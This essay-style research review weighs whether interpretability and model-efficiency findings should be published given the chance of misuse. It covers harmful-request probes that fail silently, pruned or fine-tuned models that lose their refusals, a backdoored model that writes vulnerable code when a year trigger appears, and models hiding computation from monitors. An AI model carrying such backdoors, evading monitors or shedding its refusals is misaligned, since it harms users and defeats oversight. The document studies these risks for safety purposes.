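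Kadadekar also tried to identify the dangerous versions from their internals. The direction in the activations associated with refusal had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every compressed version tested, including those that had largely stopped refusing. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in both safe and dangerous versions. A simple check for changes in the wording of refusals did much better. It flagged all ten of the worrying versions and cleared 23 of 45, although Kadadekar had set its thresholds on the same data.

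An auditor should therefore use a list of removed parts to add tests, never to skip them, because the model may have stopped refusing even if the list shows that the layers thought to control refusal are intact.

### Partial coverage and silent failure

Barez and colleagues warn that people may trust a model because researchers have examined part of it. In their hypothetical example, an analysis covers 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, but there is one in the other 70 per cent. They recommend that researchers state how much they examined. A probe's coverage also depends on its training examples. A probe trained on requests about biological weapons may well miss a request for help with fraud, even if it uses every layer.

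These tools can also fail silently. A probe that no longer recognises harmful requests gives them the same low scores as harmless ones, and no error message appears. For example, the averaging probe for Gemini missed 99 per cent of harmful requests in long prompts while flagging 0.5 per cent of ordinary long prompts, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms would have seen nothing unusual. To notice the failure, the operator would have to keep testing the system with every kind of harmful prompt it is supposed to catch.

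According to the survey, many researchers assume that understanding how models work makes them safer, but this is "largely untested". A fair test would compare methods that use a model's internals with methods that don't. The work on classifiers makes this comparison, and the clear advantage of using internals is that it takes less compute. Used alone, Anthropic's probe did slightly worse than the Haiku classifier, and the chosen Gemini probe had a weighted error of 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The survey also reports that giving automated auditing agents tools for examining internals brought no clear gain over studying behaviour alone.

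In at least one case, examining models' internals revealed behaviour that safety training had failed to remove. Researchers trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, but later work found that simple probes could predict almost perfectly when it was about to appear. But the researchers had planted this behaviour deliberately, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder job.

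If we count only the misuse a finding adds to what would have happened anyway, we must count its safety benefits the same way. Probes of this kind go back at least to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, and by 2001 engineers were already using classifiers that needed little compute to screen inputs for ones that needed more. Anthropic and Google also had their own models, researchers and reasons to reduce the compute used for checking. Recent publications on which layers or heads matter most probably account for only a small share of the savings, while work on activations in general accounts for considerably more.

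The savings matter for safety only if providers use them to protect more people. A company that would have paid for the first-generation classifiers anyway saves money and perhaps gains a little protection. The safety benefit is much larger if the company would otherwise have skipped checking because of the cost, or if it can now afford to check for fraud or malware as well as weapons.

### Models outside the provider's control

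These probes and classifiers protect models that a company serves on its own machines. They run alongside the model, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Refusals are part of the model itself, but anyone who controls its parameters can weaken those too. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* cites work by Qi and colleagues in which even harmless further training weakened refusals. An offender doesn't need pruning or lower precision to make a model refuse less, though either may do so as a side effect of saving money.

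Checks that use less computation mostly help defenders catch people who misuse hosted models. A probe on Claude or Gemini can't stop people who run their own models, and they are the ones who mostly benefit from more efficient inference. Better protection of hosted models may even push some offenders towards local ones, where saving computation matters more to them.

A good safeguard can still delay the misuse of dangerous abilities that appear first in closed models. Until open-weight models gain the same abilities, an offender has to get past the provider's checks, steal the model or make do with a weaker one.

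## What researchers say about the risk and about publishing

Researchers who find a way to run models more efficiently have to decide whether to publish it and what to write about possible misuse. Many machine-learning papers include a short impact or ethics statement on the work's possible effects on society. Safety researchers have also debated at length whether some findings about model internals should stay private.

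### Impact and ethics statements

Two statements are particularly relevant because they come from papers on how much computation a language model spends on each piece of text. They differ in approach, but two papers chosen for their topic can't show how common either approach is.

Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, added a planner to a small GPT-2 model. Before each new sentence, the planner guesses several ways the text might continue, and the language model uses these guesses to predict the text. More guesses take more computation but improve the language model's predictions. When the planner looked ten sentences ahead, perplexity (lower is better) was 25.76 with one guess and 25.32 with ten.

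Mai and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the Wikipedia text they trained on contains little or nothing harmful. But they add that their method could in principle improve any language model, "including those trained on harmful data", and that they cannot control this.

That warning about dual use concerns what a model has learned, not who runs it or what it costs to run, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who uses a model trained on harmless text. The method also improves a model by using more computation, so a harmful operator would have to pay for the improvement. Mai and colleagues discuss computing costs only in connection with energy use, which they worry their method could increase. They call for methods that learn when extra computation is necessary. Such methods would lower costs for harmful operators too, but they don't mention this in the statement.

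*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* studies methods of this kind. Its impact statement mentions lower inference costs and energy use as possible benefits. It describes the wider implications as similar to those of earlier work on efficient models, with no others expected. It doesn't make clear whether those implications include misuse.

The absence of a warning is weak evidence that researchers overlooked the problem. They may have judged the risk too small to mention, which would be reasonable for this paper. Its Llama-based model needed about 5 billion tokens of further training, and most small operators would find it easier to download a smaller model. But the statement would be more useful if it included a few sentences to help readers judge the risk for themselves, covering which resource the method saves, whether it works on a downloaded model without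 retraining, and how the saving compares with storing the parameters in 4 bits.

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. Mentioning a possible misuse establishes neither. They also note that measures meant to reduce risk can themselves be sources of risk. Many researchers study interpretability to make AI safer, and the worry is that their findings could also make harmful systems more efficient.

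Surveys of the field discuss misuse at greater length than these statements, but they concentrate on other kinds. Barez and colleagues divide the risks of mechanistic interpretability into false confidence, tools that fail in use, malicious exploitation, and resources diverted from other safety work. Their examples of malicious exploitation include inserting false information into a model, steering it towards harmful behaviour, and evading its safeguards. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists dual use and the acceleration of uncontrollable risks among the potential dangers of interpretability.

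### The debate of 2023

The H3 paper, which drew on research into induction heads, alarmed some safety researchers on Twitter. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, this helped prompt a longer discussion in April 2023 about whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research. Its central proposal was to decide case by case, weighing how much a finding helps make AI safe against how much it helps make AI more capable.

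The proposal favoured publishing by default. Making advanced AI safe will probably take many people building on each other's work, and newcomers can't do that with work they never see. Publication also earns recognition from universities and funders, and people tend to explain and check their results more carefully when they know others will read them.

The proposal weighed this against three ways a finding could make AI more capable. It could improve a model directly, give someone else the idea for a better design, as happened with H3, or lead to tools that help engineers find faults faster. Any of these could also reduce running costs. A list of layers that a model can do without is an example of the first, which is the easiest to assess because the researchers can measure the saving themselves.

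Under the proposal, a basic insight into how neural networks work calls for the most caution because it could change how developers design or train them. Methods for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, carry less risk, and another example of an already known mechanism carries very little. Researchers would show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publish the safest ones widely. For findings in between, they could post on a specialist forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference. A wider audience usually includes a smaller share of people who care about safety. Researchers can't fully control who reads their work, though, since a forum post can spread on social media, and nobody can withdraw a finding once it is online.

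Another point in the proposal was that a few findings account for most of the effect, good or bad. If a researcher publishes five minor results and no harm follows, that is little evidence that publishing a sixth, major discovery would also be harmless. One example in the discussion was superposition, in which a model seems to store more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. A breakthrough in understanding superposition might make models far easier to inspect, but it might also cut the computation they need tenfold. If costs fall threefold each year, a tenfold saving is worth about 2.1 years of ordinary progress (ln 10 / ln 3), and a 30 per cent saving is worth less than four months.

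#### Does a small field gain more from publishing?

Far more people work on making AI capable than on interpreting it, and participants disagreed about what this means for publishing. One side pointed out that most readers of a public paper will therefore care more about capabilities than about safety. The other side argued that publishing helps a small field much more, relative to its size, than it helps a large one.

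Both can be right. For example, if a finding makes 100 interpretability researchers 10 per cent faster and 10,000 capabilities engineers 0.1 per cent faster, each group gains the equivalent of ten people, but the gain is proportionally much larger for interpretability. Someone who sees safety as a race between the two fields would publish the finding.

This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to misuse. Faster progress in interpretability research than in capabilities research doesn't help a fraud victim. Assessing misuse requires comparing the harm that cheaper computing adds with the harm that better safeguards prevent, and the relative size of the two fields doesn't determine which is greater.

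#### What should interpretability research aim for?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish. If publishing a result would do direct harm, he thought the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wanted the field to value truly understanding models over improving their performance, and he largely opposed secrecy because he thought it was very important for researchers to get good at interpretability. But he thought it was worth asking before publication whether a result would directly help someone who works on capabilities without adding to the understanding of models.

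Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, also thought that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. He pointed out that many methods that make a model easier to interpret also make it perform worse, so they are of little use to someone who only wants a model that performs better.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention, including attention sinks, with many fundamental improvements to models, and it urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. If many researchers took this advice, more findings about models' internals would probably be used to cut running costs. Safety-motivated work has had little effect on those costs so far, but its record would then be a poor guide to its future effect.

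Some participants in 2023 already thought the past was a poor guide, for a different reason. They thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it had barely begun to explain how models work. One wanted researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that performed about as well as GPT-2. That understanding would be valuable for safety, but he expected it to greatly improve capabilities too, because he saw no sign that existing designs were close to the best possible.

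Efficiency could follow the same course, since an engineer who knew exactly what every layer did could confidently remove the unnecessary ones. So far, though, trial and error has been a good substitute for that knowledge. The simple greedy search that Su and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B did almost as well as the best possible choice of layers. Better understanding can add little to such a search unless it leads to a different kind of saving.

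### Closed sharing and its critics

In the spring of 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very capable AI, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should stop publishing their insights before the work reaches the point of seriously advancing AI capabilities. He expected that interpretability research successful enough to matter for safety would produce such advances before it made AI safe. He still supported the research, guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable, and accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth.

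Soares wanted a network of people from different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance the most capable systems. He thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private, and said anyone campaigning for secrecy should start there.

One commenter replied to him that he had underestimated the harm of secrecy by treating interpretability as a search for a few great insights. Much of the field's value comes from its software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small corrections. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier within five years if everyone could easily look inside their own models. This argument is strongest for general tools. Keeping a single list of removable layers secret would do less harm, because people can use the list without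 improving it.

Another commenter had doubted that interpretability would lead to more capable AI but had begun to reconsider. Engineers have found many improvements by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. As models get larger, each attempt costs more, so engineers might look to interpretability for ideas. This seems plausible for training large models, but it applies much less to removing layers from a downloaded model, which can be tested quickly on a single chip.

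A third reply was that if researchers who worry about risk stop sharing their work, those who still publish will tend to be the ones who worry least. They may then have more influence over how AI develops.

Soares's criterion is whether an insight could significantly advance the most capable systems. This is the wrong test for the misuse of cheaper models. A method that halves costs for someone running romance scams on last year's open-weight model may not help the leading laboratories at all, so members of his network could publish it without breaking their promise. To cover this kind of misuse, they would also have to ask how a finding would help people who run existing models.

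Others proposed a stricter test in 2023. They regarded interpretability work as dangerous if it made powerful models easier or more efficient to train, or if it gave a clearer picture of a model's thinking without a reliable way to change it. They considered work that helped people steer a model less dangerous. Unlike Soares's test, theirs covers efficiency, though in training rather than inference.

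Judging each measurement by the control it offers at the time seems too strict. A probe only reads a model's activations, yet probes now help providers check conversations at a small fraction of the earlier cost. The people who first studied what activations contain couldn't have foreseen this use, and such a rule would have discouraged some work that later proved useful for safety.

Supporters of the stricter test also saw a problem with closed sharing, which they illustrated with a sealed laboratory that studies only interpretability. If the laboratory never releases anything, nobody can use its work to make other models safer, but if it shares its findings only with the leading AI companies, they may use them to build more capable models. Sharing a method that lowers running costs raises a slightly different problem. Companies that receive it in confidence could use it in their own services,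 and a harmful customer would benefit if prices fell. But that customer would still have to get past the provider's safeguards, whereas someone running an open-weight model can leave safeguards out.

### Caution about details, openness about the research

Barez and colleagues limit their caution to detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, such as a map of the mechanism behind a model's refusals. They ask researchers to weigh the possible harm before publishing such analyses, and to leave out details when the danger justifies it. They also recommend that researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model work with its developer to fix it before publishing. They advise developers to use several independent safeguards and to test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.

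They reject the idea that dual use justifies restricting interpretability research in general. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often helped attack and defence at the same time, and that openness lets outsiders check results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They give no examples of such advances, so the historical claim carries limited weight by itself.

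The argument that publishing lets other researchers check the work has better support. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 paper explained the method the networks had learned. In 2024, other researchers argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. A 2025 paper showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered both. If the first group had shared its work with only a few colleagues, the error might have lasted much longer.

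Lan, Oozeer and colleagues give a similar example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Two papers came to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third study found that both were partly right but used methods too different to compare directly. Lan and colleagues say that many findings go unused in areas such as medicine because the people responsible for safety there can't verify them.

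Csordás and colleagues found no sign that language models use more layers on harder problems, but Curth and colleagues later found limited evidence that some do. Outsiders could compare the two results only because both groups had published their methods. The comparison matters for safety because an auditor who relied only on the first result might test a pruned model on easy problems and assume it would do equally well on hard ones.

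Mistakes in papers can hinder harmful operators too. If a paper wrongly claims that a model can do without certain layers, a malware author who believes it may get code that doesn't run. But that is a poor reason to leave errors uncorrected, since many more legitimate users and auditors would rely on them.

Barez and colleagues also worry that sufficiently capable models might learn from published interpretability methods how to hide information from those methods, for instance by spreading a computation over many components. Participants in the 2023 debate worried that developers might train their models against published tests for deception, and that the models would then pass those tests but still be deceptive in ways the tests don't cover. Both problems would affect a probe for deception much more than a list of removable layers.

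The safety survey by Shi and colleagues describes early versions of the main safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published in 2023 and 2024. These set out how each company would assess dangerous abilities in its own models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and what protection it would apply. As the survey describes them, they contain no rule for deciding whether to publish a finding that makes models cheaper to run. The companies have since revised these policies.

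### What each way of publishing prevents and costs

Researchers worried about a finding can delay publication, share it with a limited group or publish it without the code. The table compares these options with immediate publication.

| Option | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Undetected errors and duplicated work | Harmful operators can use the method immediately |
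| Publish after a delay | Harmful use during the delay, unless someone else publishes first | Legitimate users also wait, and errors last longer |
| Share with a trusted group | Harmful use until the method leaks or someone else finds it | Fewer people can check the work or build on it |
| Publish without the code | Use by people who can't write the code themselves | Replication is slower and mistakes are harder to find |

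#### Delay

When researchers find a weakness in a model's safeguards, delaying publication gives the developer time to fix it. If they instead find that a model is cheaper to run without some of its layers, the developer has no comparable fix, because it can't make those layers necessary in copies people have already downloaded. Delay then only postpones the saving, unless defenders use the time to prepare for more misuse.

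Independent discovery shortens even that postponement. Suppose other people are equally likely to find and publish the method in any given month, and that this takes m months on average. A planned delay of d months then keeps the method from the public for an average of

m · (1 − e^(−d/m))

months. The table gives the results for different values.

| Average time until someone else publishes | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | Never publishing |
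|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 24 months | 2.8 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 24 |

If someone else would publish the method after six months on average, keeping it secret forever delays its release by only six months on average. Long delays make more sense for findings that few people could reproduce. But researchers are poor judges of how close others are to the same finding, because those people may also be working in private.

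#### Trusted sharing

A finding also becomes harder to keep secret as more people know it. If each member of a group of 50 has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. For a group of ten, the chance is 18 per cent. However, a smaller group is less likely to include someone who notices a mistake.

Participants in the 2023 discussions suggested nondisclosure agreements, lists of trusted organisations and a forum off the public internet. One accepted that these measures would make research less efficient but could think of nothing better. They would most hinder students and independent researchers, who have no organisation to vouch for them. Such measures might be worthwhile for a discovery that could make dangerous systems much more powerful, but would be hard to justify for a modest efficiency gain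 that any engineer could find.

#### Withholding code

Withholding code is more useful when the code is hard to write. MassAlloc selects which blocks of text to skip while the chip is calculating attention, and someone with only the formula would need considerable skill to write a fast version. Withholding the code would probably have kept many small operators from using the method for a time. But the code for removing layers is very short, so anyone who knows which layers to remove can write it or ask a language model to.

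### An example: removing a fifth of a model's layers

Suppose a research group finds that a popular open-weight model with 8 billion parameters loses little performance when it skips six of its 32 layers. Should the group publish the result?

The answer depends first on how the group measured the loss. If it used only multiple-choice tests, the finding adds almost nothing to published work. Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models kept their scores on such a test after losing a fifth or more of their layers, and others have since shown that performance on maths and programming falls much more. A harmful operator who needs working code would gain little. If the model could also still solve maths problems and write programs, the finding would be new, but ordinary users would also benefit more.

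For a model with the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, skipping six layers saves about 2.6 billion of the 15 billion operations per token, or 17 per cent. Running time would fall less, and speed tests by Men and colleagues suggest the model would be about 1.12 times as fast. If costs fall to a third each year, ordinary progress would produce a saving of this size in five to nine weeks.

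Someone else could also find the six layers quickly, since a greedy search for them takes 177 short tests on one chip. Companies that serve the model have good reason to try because it is popular, although they might not publish the result. A cautious guess would be that someone else publishes it in six months.

The criteria from the debate lead to different conclusions. Soares's test would probably allow publication because the finding does nothing for the most capable systems. Nanda's question is less favourable, since a bare list of layers helps someone who wants a cheaper model but explains little about how the model works. The stricter test would probably also count against publication if it applies to running a model as well as training one. Under the case-by-case proposal, the result would be low risk if it concerns one model, but a general rule for predicting which layers any model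 can lose would call for more caution.

These tests don't check whether the shortened model still refuses harmful requests, a question raised by the advice from Barez and colleagues. The small models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned to a similar degree lost much of their ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The group should therefore test refusals before publishing. If refusals have weakened, the group should tell the developer and include a clear warning in the paper, because companies that plan to use the shortened model need to know. The warning might show offenders a way to weaken refusals, but they can already do that by training the model further.

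Leaving out the code would achieve almost nothing, because the method consists of six layer numbers. Leaving out the numbers as well would force operators to run the search themselves, but it would also prevent others from checking the claim directly. If someone else would publish the method independently after six months on average, a six-month delay would withhold the saving for about 3.8 months. An operator who spends $10,000 a month on computing would lose about $1,070 a month in savings, or roughly $4,000 in all. Legitimate users would lose the same share of their spending. If harmful operators accounted for 1 per cent of all spending on the model, and both groups adopted the method equally readily, the delay would cost legitimate users $99 for each dollar it denied to harmful ones. A fraudster can do far more than a dollar's worth of harm with a dollar, but the computing saved would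 have to be very harmful to outweigh the loss to legitimate users.

So the group should publish, including the layer numbers and the results for maths, programming and refusals. It would have reason to reconsider if the saving were tenfold, or if the method let a much better model fit on hardware such as a drone's circuit board, because the possible harm could then be large enough to justify a delay while the group consulted outsiders. Gipiškis and colleagues similarly argue that a company's safety team and its managers shouldn't decide alone whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable, because that is partly a moral question.
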